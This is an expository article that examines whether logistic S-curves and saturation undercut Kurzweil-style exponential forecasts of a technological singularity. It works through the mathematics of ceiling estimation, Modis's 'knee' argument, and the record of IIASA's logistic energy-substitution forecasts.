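# Logistic-Curve and Saturation Objections to Exponential Singularity Forecasts

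## Exponential forecasts of a singularity and the objection from S-curves

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which change comes so fast that it alters human life irreversibly. Forecasts of a singularity often start from growth curves. For example, the computing power a dollar buys has doubled many times since the late nineteenth century, and a forecaster who extends that curve for a few more decades predicts machines far more powerful than the human brain. A common objection is that nothing real keeps growing this way. Rabbits that reach a new habitat multiply until they run short of food and space, and then their numbers level off. On a graph, such growth looks like a stretched letter S, and its early part is hard to tell from a curve that rises without limit. Critics argue that today's trends are the early part of an S.

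### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the doubling time stays the same. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow exponentially.

A logistic curve starts out exponential and grows fastest at its inflection point, halfway to a ceiling, M. Growth then slows as the curve approaches the ceiling, and this slowing is called saturation. Strictly, "logistic" refers to one formula, while "S-curve" and "sigmoid" refer to the general shape.

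In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is C/(T − t), where t is time, C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula divides by zero.

The three quantities below all start at 1. The logistic one has a ceiling of 100 and at first grows almost exactly as fast as the exponential one.

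| Period | Exponential (doubles every period) | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Hyperbolic, 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 5 |
| 9 | 512 | 83.8 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | infinite |

After two periods the exponential and logistic quantities differ by about 3%, but after ten the exponential one is eleven times as large. The hyperbolic quantity grows slowest for most of the run, taking five periods to double once. But its next doubling takes two and a half periods, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before period 10.

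An exponential curve has no date that marks a singularity. The "knee" that people see on its graph does not mark one either, because it moves when the vertical scale changes. A forecaster who dates a singularity from exponential growth therefore has to get a threshold from somewhere else.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The best-known forecasts come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who explained his reasoning in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that an evolutionary process uses the results of each stage to build the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially, and he counted technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade, and concluded that the 21st century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

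Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end reproduces Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years. The ten decades contribute 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years, for a total of 20,460. (Letting the rate rise smoothly gives closer to 15,000.) The same method yields his figure of a century of progress in 25 years, with 20 years from the first decade, 40 from the second and 40 from half of the third. About half of the 20,000 years fall in the 2090s, so the total depends heavily on the doublings continuing to the end of the century.

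The law rests on a simple model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help people design better computers. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. He then multiplies that rate by spending on computers, which he assumes also grows exponentially. The percentage growth rate now rises exponentially too, a pattern he calls double exponential growth. He added spending to the model to fit the historical data. When he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a scale that turns exponential growth into a straight line, the line curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every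 two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay.

Double exponential growth is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil has said since 2001 that rates of change will not become infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg points out that spending in Kurzweil's model grows independently of knowledge. If growing knowledge raised spending at all, the equations would reach infinity in a finite time.

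The model has no term that slows growth, and Kurzweil discusses limits in prose instead. He accepts that each paradigm (a method of solving a problem) follows an S-curve, but expects a new paradigm to take over each time the old one levels off. He also accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but thinks this limit will not matter for a century or more.

### The date of 2045

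Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, repeated the decade-long doubling time and gave the definition of a singularity with which this subject usually starts: a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He dated it to around 2045. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructed how he got there:

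- By the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. That makes a billion such purchases, or 10²⁶ computations per second of new capacity every year.
- Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together is also about 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ on its own. One year's new capacity is then a billion times that of all human brains.

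Kurzweil placed the singularity in the mid-2040s because he judged the change of the early 2030s too small to count as one. AI Impacts finds no reason to set the threshold there. It writes that a billionfold increase might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. An exponential curve has no bend that would mark the date, so Kurzweil had to choose a threshold, and a different choice moves the singularity by a decade or more.

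The climb from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is also very steep, requiring thirty doublings in roughly thirteen years, or one about every five months. In 2024, Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* put the current pace at one doubling about every sixteen months, and at that pace thirty doublings take forty years. Steady exponential growth would therefore miss 2045 by this route, so growth has to keep speeding up to meet that date.

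Kurzweil still holds to his date. In his 2024 book he writes that the world is "on schedule" for a singularity around 2045, and that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that people cannot tell it from a human. He first gave the 2029 date in 1999. His main evidence is that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. He stood by his forecasts in September 2026, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on the Hungarian news site ma.hu. A month later the economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reprinted a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, another technology that remains twenty years away. Quiggin thinks the whole forecast depends chiefly on Moore's law, the long-running trend of chipmakers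 fitting more and more transistors on a chip.

### What "singularity" means

How much an S-curve would undermine a forecast depends on what the forecaster means by "singularity". Sandberg lists nine senses of the word and finds three main groups among them.

*Accelerating change* is exponential or faster growth in technology that brings economic and social change with it. Sandberg places Kurzweil in this category. A *prediction horizon* is a point beyond which nobody can foresee events from present knowledge, either because change is too rapid or because minds greater than ours are causing it. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback process in which intelligent systems improve themselves, and the improved systems do so again. Many writers mix these senses, including Kurzweil, who also calls the change he expects a singularity because people today cannot comprehend it.

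Only accelerating change is a claim about a historical trend. Sandberg thinks fits to past data can probably neither support nor refute the other two. A critic who shows that growth in some long data series is leveling off has therefore at least partly answered Kurzweil, but has not yet answered someone who expects an intelligence explosion.

The singularity can also be understood as a point on an S-curve. Suppose nature contains a finite stock of useful facts, and new ones become harder to find as the known ones accumulate. Knowledge then follows a logistic curve. Sandberg suggests that the singularity would be the inflection point, a transition, very brief by historical standards, from a world without technology to one with all the technology possible. In the table above, the logistic quantity covers 70% of the distance to its ceiling in five periods, from 4 to 9. Sandberg connects this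 sense with Theodore Modis, who is also one of Kurzweil's main critics. People who use the word this way can accept everything the critics say about saturation and still expect a singularity.

### Two arguments that need no curve

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

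In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good and argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still greater intelligence in still less time. He compared this to an earlier speedup, when humans became able to try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does.

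Good and Vinge argue from what a machine smarter than people could do, not from a fitted curve, so the trend leading up to that machine could have almost any shape. Sandberg even describes a version in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line. It starts so low that people hardly notice the rise until it passes through the narrow range of human ability and exceeds it.

Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over previous decades. He also described how this forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement.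 There would be some very powerful machines but no runaway improvement. Vinge thus treated levelling off as evidence against a singularity, provided that it came before machines could take over their own design. Whether self-improvement would itself reach a limit is a separate question.

### The objection, step by step

Written out in premises, the objection from S-curves runs as follows:

1. Growth in a finite world has a ceiling.
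2. Growth towards a ceiling looks exponential at first.
3. So the exponential trends that forecasters observe today will level off.
4. So there will be no singularity.

The claim that growth has a ceiling is well supported for anything made of matter. Sandberg gives a version that holds even for a civilisation that spreads through space. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth. This limits the rate of growth but doesn't impose a ceiling, because cubic growth never levels off. The claim is less certain for knowledge. Physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, but the limit is enormous, on the order of 10⁴³ bits for a one-kilogram system a metre in size. Nobody knows whether the stock of useful facts is finite.

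Early logistic growth is mathematically similar to exponential growth, so a trend can look exponential for a long time and still be heading toward a ceiling. This similarity can't be used to predict when the ceiling will begin to slow growth.

Kurzweil accepts that growth must meet a limit, but disagrees with his critics about how far away it is. In his 2005 book, he expects the law of accelerating returns to hold until intelligence comes close to "saturating" the matter and energy in our part of the universe, after which intelligence can only spread outwards.

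The steps above do not establish that there will be no singularity. That conclusion also requires the premise that *growth will level off before the transforming change arrives*, which the objection usually leaves out. Against Good and Vinge, the premise must be the more specific one that progress will stall before machines can design better machines, or that their self-improvement will fizzle out soon after it begins.

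One of Kurzweil's own parables shows that growth with a ceiling can still do great harm. The lily pads on a lake double every few days. While they cover less than 1% of the water, the owner thinks it safe to go on holiday. A few weeks and seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. Kurzweil tells the story to show how exponential growth takes people by surprise. But the lake is finite, so the pads' growth looks exponential early on and stops when they reach the shore, which is too late to save the fish.

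Kurzweil's forecast of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century can be used to illustrate a similar point. Suppose that the rate of progress doubles every decade until 2050 and then halves every decade, so that total progress follows an S-curve with its inflection point at mid-century. By the reckoning used earlier, the century would then bring about 930 years of progress, 620 up to 2050 and 310 after it, and Kurzweil's forecast would be too high by a factor of about 22. But he put the whole twentieth century at only about 25 such years, so the twenty-first would still see about 37 times as much change. To rule out a singularity, a critic who shows that progress follows an S-curve must therefore also estimate the curve's ceiling and show that it lies below the level at which human life changes irreversibly.

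## The logistic curve, and when it can be told apart from an exponential

The ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from early measurements, because it has almost no effect on the first part of the curve.

### The logistic equation

The logistic equation is:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the quantity that grows, such as the number of rabbits in a field, and dX/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. M is the ceiling. The constant a is the growth rate X would have with no ceiling, so a = 0.1 means about 10% a year. The factor (1 − X/M) is the share of the ceiling still unfilled. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis (2012) states the same rule in words, saying that the rate of growth is proportional to both the growth already accomplished and the growth still to come.

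To solve the equation, write f for X/M, the share of the ceiling already reached. Forecasters call this share the penetration. Then take the ratio of the filled share to the unfilled share, f/(1 − f). Differentiating this ratio and substituting the logistic equation shows that it grows at the constant rate a. The ratio therefore keeps growing exponentially even while X levels off. If t₀ is the time at which the two shares are equal, then

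f/(1 − f) = e^(a(t − t₀))

where e is about 2.718. Solving for X gives the logistic curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

The height M, the steepness a and the midpoint date t₀ determine the curve. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and X is almost exactly the exponential M e^(a(t − t₀)). The percentage growth rate is a(1 − f), where f = X/M, so it has fallen by a tenth when X reaches 10% of M and by half at the midpoint. Growing from 10% to 90% of M takes as long as 6.3 doublings at the initial rate.

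### How fast the exponential pulls away

When a logistic curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling M, its value is Mf. The exponential that matches the early part of the curve, M e^(a(t − t₀)), then equals Mf/(1 − f), so it is higher by f/(1 − f) times the logistic value.

| Penetration | Gap, as a share of the current value | Gap, as a share of the ceiling | Ceiling, as a multiple of the current value |
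|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 20 |
| 10% | 11% | 1.1% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 1.9% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 2 |

Modis's 2012 chapter has a longer table with the same gaps, 15% at 13% penetration and 100% at the midpoint. He describes them as fractions of the ceiling, but they are fractions of the current value. The gap reaches 15% of the ceiling only at about 32% penetration. Modis expects most readers to agree that the two patterns can no longer be confused when the gap is 15%.

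In practice a gap of that size is easy to miss, because an analyst doesn't know the matching exponential in advance and has to fit one to the same data. The best fit has a slightly lower growth rate than the matching exponential, which hides part of the bend. This happened with one of Modis's own examples, cumulative US oil production since 1859. An exponential fitted the data about as well as a logistic curve up to 1951, when penetration had reached around 20%.

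### Two ceilings that fit the same early data

The example below compares two logistic curves whose ceilings differ tenfold. Curve A, the logistic quantity from the table in the previous section, has a ceiling of 100. Curve B has a ceiling of 1,000 and starts 2% higher. If nothing slowed them, A would double every period and B would grow by 93.5%.

| Period | Curve A (ceiling 100) | Curve B (ceiling 1,000) |
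|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.81 |
| 3 | 7.48 | 7.34 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 72.1 | 167 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 429 |

Up to period 4, the curves differ by at most about 2%. By period 10, curve B is nearly five times as high as curve A and has more than half of its growth left.

If each measurement has a typical error of 5%, an analyst would need about eight independent measurements at each of the first five dates to separate the two curves with 95% confidence. With only one measurement at each date, both curves would fit the data. An exponential that grows by 93% a period, with no ceiling, would fit too, because it also stays within 2.5% of curve A up to period 4.

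Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, ran a larger test of this kind on simulated epidemics. They generated case counts from a slightly generalised logistic model with a final size of 20,000 cases, added random noise, and fitted the model to longer and longer stretches of the data. They repeated this 500 times for each setting. The final size had the widest range of uncertainty of the model's parameters, and data from before the peak in new cases (the inflection point of the cumulative curve) did little to narrow it. With noisier data, the uncertainty sometimes increased as the epidemic began to slow, and it dropped sharply only once the data extended past the peak.

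### Why turning points are hard to predict

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, explained why a logistic curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data in the post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. In the logistic equation, aX is a growth term and (1 − X/M) is a damping term, where M is the ceiling. While X climbs from 1% to 5% of M, the damping term falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. Estimating the ceiling from these data therefore means distinguishing an exponential from another whose growth rate is 4% lower, at the very beginning of both. With perfect data, three measurements would be enough to determine M, a and t₀. Noisy data would also be enough if there were many measurements with independent errors.

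Armstrong mainly argues that even perfect data may not help, because a real process need not follow the logistic formula. An epidemic follows it only if everyone has the same number of friends, drawn at random from the population, and meets them equally often. In reality, the damping might be weak at first and strong later, or the other way round. A forecaster therefore has to guess both the form and the size of the damping term when that term has hardly any effect.

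*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which the damping term stays at exactly 1 until X reaches half its ceiling, and only then begins to fall. Growth up to that point is purely exponential, so even infinitely many exact measurements from this period would not reveal the ceiling. The paper also simulates two epidemics, each in a population made up of two groups with different immunity and incubation periods. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged strongly. The same could happen with new technologies, because the first buyers are enthusiasts, and if later buyers are different, early sales give no information about how many people will eventually buy.

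Early fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and Armstrong's team found that they usually place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. The team therefore recommends treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is strongest at the start. They cite a July 2020 forecast by Peipei Wang and three co-authors, who used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would peak in late October of that year and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021, at least ten times that many people had caught it.

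Outside knowledge can sometimes make up for what early data lack. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than the population contains, so its curve has a known upper limit. Technical progress in general has no equivalent of population size to supply such a limit. Knowing the growth rate in advance should also help, and Sandberg and colleagues tested this on a curve with a ceiling of 1. They took five noisy measurements, the last at 27% penetration, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, and it moved to 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. This is weak evidence because they had assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the average of that range is already 1 without any data.

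### Debecker and Modis on the size of the error

Alain Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how far off a fitted ceiling is likely to be. They ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data and tabulated the errors in M, a and t₀, which depend on how accurate the data points are and how much of the curve they cover. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives ±20% for much the same conditions, but with 95% confidence.

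Modis has used these tables for several of his forecasts. The population figure below comes from his 2012 chapter, and the energy figures come from *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024).

| Series | Share of the curve covered | Uncertainty of the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from traditional wells | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
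| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World population since the year 0 | 23% | up to ±75% | 90% |

The error grows quickly as the data cover less of the curve. But using the tables involves circular reasoning, which matters for any trend still in its early stages. To look up the uncertainty of the ceiling, a forecaster must know what share of the curve the data cover, and that share depends on the ceiling. In the worked example, a measurement of 14 in period 4 is 14% of one ceiling and 1.4% of the other.

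Modis's population figures illustrate the problem. His fit to the years 0 to 2000 has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, reached around the year 2700. An error of 75% either way gives a range from about 0.4 to 3.1 trillion. But the penetration of 23% cannot be right for this ceiling, because the 6 billion people alive in 2000 were only about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion. A penetration of 23% would put the ceiling at about 26 billion. In the same chapter, Modis also fits a logistic curve to the years 1900 to 2009 alone, and that curve flattens out on a graph whose scale ends at 10 billion. The ceilings of the two fits are more than a hundred times apart, a far larger difference than a 75% error allows.

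The tables also assume that growth stays on a single logistic curve. US oil production did so until about 2008, when it had completed some 80% of the curve. Then fracking, which extracts oil from shale by cracking the rock with pressurised fluid, sharply increased output. Modis then fitted a separate curve to fracked oil, using data up to April 2018. He predicted that fracking would peak in February 2021, give or take a year and a half, and forecast total US output of 4,055 million barrels in 2020 and 2,900 million in 2025. The 2020 forecast was close to the actual 4,144 million barrels in the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*. But output then rose to a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, according to the agency's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026). That is about 4,960 million barrels for the year, 71% more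 than Modis forecast.

Modis knows that such forecasts tend to be too low. He wrote in 2007 that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow, and that he had seen excellent fits fail when new data came in. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the result with the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years, though within the error he expected.

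### Modis's "knee" argument

Modis nevertheless thinks that the logistic curve limits how much growth any seemingly exponential trend can have left. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that many technologies were approaching the "knee" of their exponential curves, the stage at which growth starts to look explosive. Since an exponential has no such bend, Modis redefines the knee as the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society. His argument then has three steps:

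1. A trend that still looks exponential has reached at most about 13% of its ceiling, because beyond that point the bend would be obvious.
2. A trend that has a serious impact on society has reached at least about 10% of its ceiling.
3. So a trend at its knee can grow only to about 7 to 10 times its present level.

Three historical cases in the 2012 chapter widen the range to 14 times. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, a short summary of the argument, Modis writes that he cannot think of any current growth process that warrants particular concern with so little growth left.

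The first step provides only a minimum for the ceiling, so the idea that little growth remains comes entirely from the second step. A trend with no visible bend might have reached 13% of its ceiling, or 1%, or a millionth. If a bend would be visible at 13%, its absence shows that the ceiling is at least about seven times the present level, but not how much higher it is. Even this minimum is slightly too high, because in the American oil data the exponential still fitted well at about 20% penetration, where the ceiling is only five times the level reached.

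For that step, Modis relies on common sense and an analogy with young trees. A seedling less than a tenth of its final height is vulnerable to rabbits, and larger animals can crush it. He infers that a growth process below 10% of its potential cannot have a very serious impact on society. However, a technology's impact depends on what it can already do, not on how much it will eventually improve. If engineers discovered that computers could one day be a thousand times faster than anyone had thought, today's computers would matter no less. Modis anticipates something like this objection. He grants that a few centimetres may seem enormous to a cell in the seedling's root, but calls that point of view inappropriate and suggests that believers in the singularity may share it. But a singularity is by definition a change in human life, so human beings are the right standard for judging its size.

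Modis uses the three historical cases to argue that knees occur near 10% of the ceiling. For oil, he places the knee in the early 1930s, when American production had reached about 7% of its ceiling and cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. This is the best of the three cases, because most of the curve was already in the data when he fitted it. But it counts against a floor of 10%, because oil had transformed transport before production reached that level. Fracking has also made the ceiling less certain by raising production above the fitted curve.

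The transistor case does not test the premise and cannot show where ceilings lie, because both the calculation and the graph assume a ceiling. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, expected three more generations of chips. If each doubled the number of transistors, the total would rise by a factor of eight at most, so Modis puts the present level at one eighth, or 12.5%, of the ceiling. For the accompanying graph, Modis constrained the curve to level off by the late 2020s.

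For population, Modis suggests a knee around 1850, when the world had 1.2 billion people, and puts this at 8% of the final ceiling. That implies a ceiling of 15 billion, which is above the top of his own graph. With a ceiling of 10 billion, the 1850 population would be 12% of the ceiling. With the 1.75 trillion ceiling of his longer fit, it would be less than 0.1%, and even the 6 billion people of 2000 would be far below the level at which Modis thinks a growth process can seriously affect society. He nevertheless cites a calculation by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support about a trillion people, and thinks population could approach such a level through further S-curves.

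These cases therefore do not establish a floor of either 10% or 7%. Modis chose the date of each knee by judgement, and only the oil curve had a ceiling that the data constrained at all well. The selection of cases is also a problem, because a trend can be included only if its ceiling is close enough to estimate. A trend with a very distant ceiling would be left out, however much it had already changed society.

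Computing is a more direct test. If the price of computation was near its knee in 2005, as Kurzweil believed, then under Modis's rule the computing power that a dollar buys could grow by a factor of 14 at most. By Kurzweil's count, it had grown by a factor of about 11,200 by 2024. Modis could reply that this growth came from several successive S-curves, each with its own limit. But Kurzweil's forecast is about the whole succession, and a limit on each curve does not limit the total unless the number of curves is also limited or the gains from successive curves shrink quickly enough.

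## Logistic substitution forecasting at IIASA and its record on energy

Modis's confidence in logistic curves goes back to work from the 1970s in which forecasters studied market shares. Because a market share cannot exceed 100%, they did not have to estimate a ceiling. Their best-known forecasts concerned the world's energy supply, and enough time has passed to check them.

### Market shares and straight lines

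In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric published *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change*. They studied cases in which a new product or process replaces an old one that does the same job, with the two together making up the whole market. They assumed that once the new one has won a few percent of the market, its share follows a logistic curve to 100%. Forecasters call this logistic substitution.

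The formula is the logistic curve of the previous section with the ceiling set at 100%. Taking logarithms gives

ln(f/(1 − f)) = a(t − t₀)

The right-hand side is a straight line in time with slope a. It crosses zero at t₀, when the old and new products each have half the market.

Two measurements are enough to draw a straight line. Suppose a new product has 5% of its market in 1960 and 20% in 1980. If f is the market share, the ratio f/(1 − f) rises from 0.053 to 0.25, and its logarithm from −2.94 to −1.39, so the slope is 0.078 a year. The line crosses zero about 18 years after 1980, so the forecast is 50% of the market in 1998, 80% in 2016 and 95% in 2036. Further measurements only reduce the effect of noise.

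This works only if the new product can eventually take the whole market. Suppose it suits just 40% of the customers. The shares of 5% and 20% are then 12.5% and 50% of the true ceiling, and another logistic curve passes exactly through both. On that curve the product has 35% of the market in 2000, compared with 54% on the first one. Fisher and Pry, as Modis notes, warned that "locked" parts of a market can stop a substitution before it is complete.

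Many real substitutions did follow straight lines. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) reproduces Fisher and Pry's graphs for steel, turpentine and paints, along with a later graph by Pry that shows the basic oxygen furnace replacing two older ways of making steel in West Germany and the United States. Earlier, Zvi Griliches (1957) found that hybrid corn replaced traditional seed along a similar S-curve in one American state after another, though at different dates and speeds.

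### Several fuels at once

Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, hypothesized that wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power are technologies competing for a single market. They took their approach from physics. They ignored prices, policies and other details and looked for quantities that stay constant over long periods.

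Fisher and Pry's formula covers only two competitors. With three or more, the shares cannot all follow logistic curves and still add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore let each energy source grow along a logistic curve, saturate, and then decline along another logistic curve. Only one source saturates at a time, the oldest one whose share is still growing. Its share is whatever remains after the model calculates all the others.

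In the made-up example below, the ratio f/(1 − f) halves every 15 years for coal and doubles every 15 years for gas. Oil supplies the rest.

| Year | Coal | Gas | Oil (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 15 | 33.3% | 18.2% | 48.5% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 30.8% | 49.2% |
| 45 | 11.1% | 47.1% | 41.8% |
| 60 | 5.9% | 64.0% | 30.1% |

Oil's share rises to almost half the market and then falls, although the calculation uses no growth rate for oil. The peak and any error in oil's share come entirely from the lines for coal and gas. If coal stopped declining at 33.3%, for example, oil's share in year 45 would be 19.6% instead of 41.8%.

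Oil must eventually leave the saturation phase and begin a logistic decline. Its path on the logarithmic scale has by then passed its peak and is curving downwards. Marchetti and Nakicenovic switch to a straight line when the ratio of the path's curvature to its slope is at a minimum, a rule they chose because it matched a number of past substitutions. They then assign the remaining share to gas, the next-oldest source.

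### Why the fits inspired confidence

The IIASA team tried the model on about 300 examples from 60 data sets, ranging from the whole world to the fuels burned in a single country's power stations, and it fitted well throughout. World energy shares between 1860 and 1974 stayed close to the model's lines through two world wars and the Great Depression. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was "as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock". A new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, roughly the same pace as in the example above.

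In their most impressive test, lines fitted only to data from 1900 to 1920 stayed close to the actual market shares for the next fifty years. The main exception was gas, which had 2% of the market in 1920, with an error of about 7 percentage points at the end of that period.

But the test was less demanding than a real forecast, because Marchetti and Nakicenovic already knew the later data when they worked out the model's rules. The period was also favourable, because no important new source of energy appeared until nuclear power reached 1% in the early 1970s. Their report acknowledges that the model cannot predict when a new technology will enter the market. The first few years also cannot show how fast a technology will grow, because outside investment often speeds up its growth until it has 2% or 3% of the market.

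Marchetti and Nakicenovic also explained some misfits after the fact. When French energy shares departed from their fitted lines during the Second World War, they remarked that everything would fit again if the five years of occupation were cancelled, as if the French energy system had hibernated.

Little in the model explained why the lines should be straight. In a theoretical companion volume, *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Peterka and Fleck (1978) wrote that even a rule that always works meets strong psychological barriers if nothing links it causally to accepted knowledge. The lack of an explanation is also a practical problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's article on long-range forecasts, *energy forecasting*, points out that models that extrapolate a trend without identifying its causes cannot adjust when conditions change.

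### The forecasts and the outcome

Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew that their forecasts differed from most others of the time. They expected coal to disappear fairly quickly and gas to play a large part for the next 50 years. Geothermal energy, solar energy and fusion would remain negligible over the same period because new sources spread slowly.

For nuclear power they had too little data to fit a line, so they assumed a cautious share of 6% in 2000 and also tried 10%. They added a hypothetical source called "solfus", for solar or fusion, which would enter the market in 2000 and grow as fast as nuclear power. By 1987 Marchetti expected solfus to reach 1% of the market around the mid-2020s.

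*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared Marchetti's forecasts for coal, oil and gas with the actual shares at the end of the twentieth century. The most recent figures in the table, from *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024), are short-range projections for 2022 based on data through 2020.

| Source | Forecast for 2000 | Actual share around 2000 | Projection for 2022 |
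|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | about 25% | 27% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 30% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% | 25% |
| Nuclear | 6% | at most about 7% | 4% |

Coal's share was two and a half times what Marchetti had forecast, and gas's share was half its forecast. Coal and oil together held 27 percentage points more of the market than he expected, and gas held 27 points less. Because oil was supposed to be in decline by then, the forecast for gas was whatever share the other sources left over, so errors in their forecasts carried over to gas.

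The figure for nuclear power in 2000 is an upper limit. Coal, oil and gas left about 13% of the market, and hydroelectric dams, which Marchetti had left out, supplied about 6%. That leaves about 7% for nuclear power and everything else, so the assumption of 6% was about right. It was more accurate than official expectations at the time. Smil (2006) recalls in *Energy at the Crossroads* that in 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, and that the country ended up with less than 7% of that.

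After 2000, however, nuclear power stopped following the line. A straight line through 1% in the early 1970s and 6% in 2000 reaches about 20% by 2022, five times the share Modis projected for that year.

Some national forecasts were even further off. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected oil to virtually disappear from West Germany's energy supply by 2000. They suggested that cars might run on liquefied natural gas, hydrogen or methanol instead, but German cars were still burning petrol and diesel in 2000.

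Solfus is harder to judge because it combines solar power and fusion. Fusion still supplies no energy, but solar arrived at about the expected time. Modis's projections put solar at about 2% of world energy in 2022 and 4% in 2025, and he thinks Marchetti was at least partly right. But if Modis's latest forecast is anywhere near correct, the expected pace was much too slow. At the old rate of 100 years from 1% to 50%, a source with 1% in 2025 would have about 3% in 2050. Modis now expects solar to supply 26% by then.

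### Temporary departures or a broken model

Marchetti and Nakicenovic believed that the energy system absorbs every disturbance "elastically", returning to its earlier trend, so they did not count departures from the trend as evidence against IIASA's model. According to Modis, supporters of logistic forecasting continued to dismiss the growing departures as "to be soon reabsorbed", and IIASA was still publishing the unchanged model in 2002.

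The energy scholar Vaclav Smil rejected this view in 2000. In a passage that Devezas and colleagues quote, he wrote, "After 1973, many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale". He argued that substitution had given way to largely stable shares, and pointed to the worldwide return of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the surprising efficiency gains in China. The shares were nearly flat from the mid-1980s, so a 1985 forecast that assumed no change would have been more accurate than the model's.

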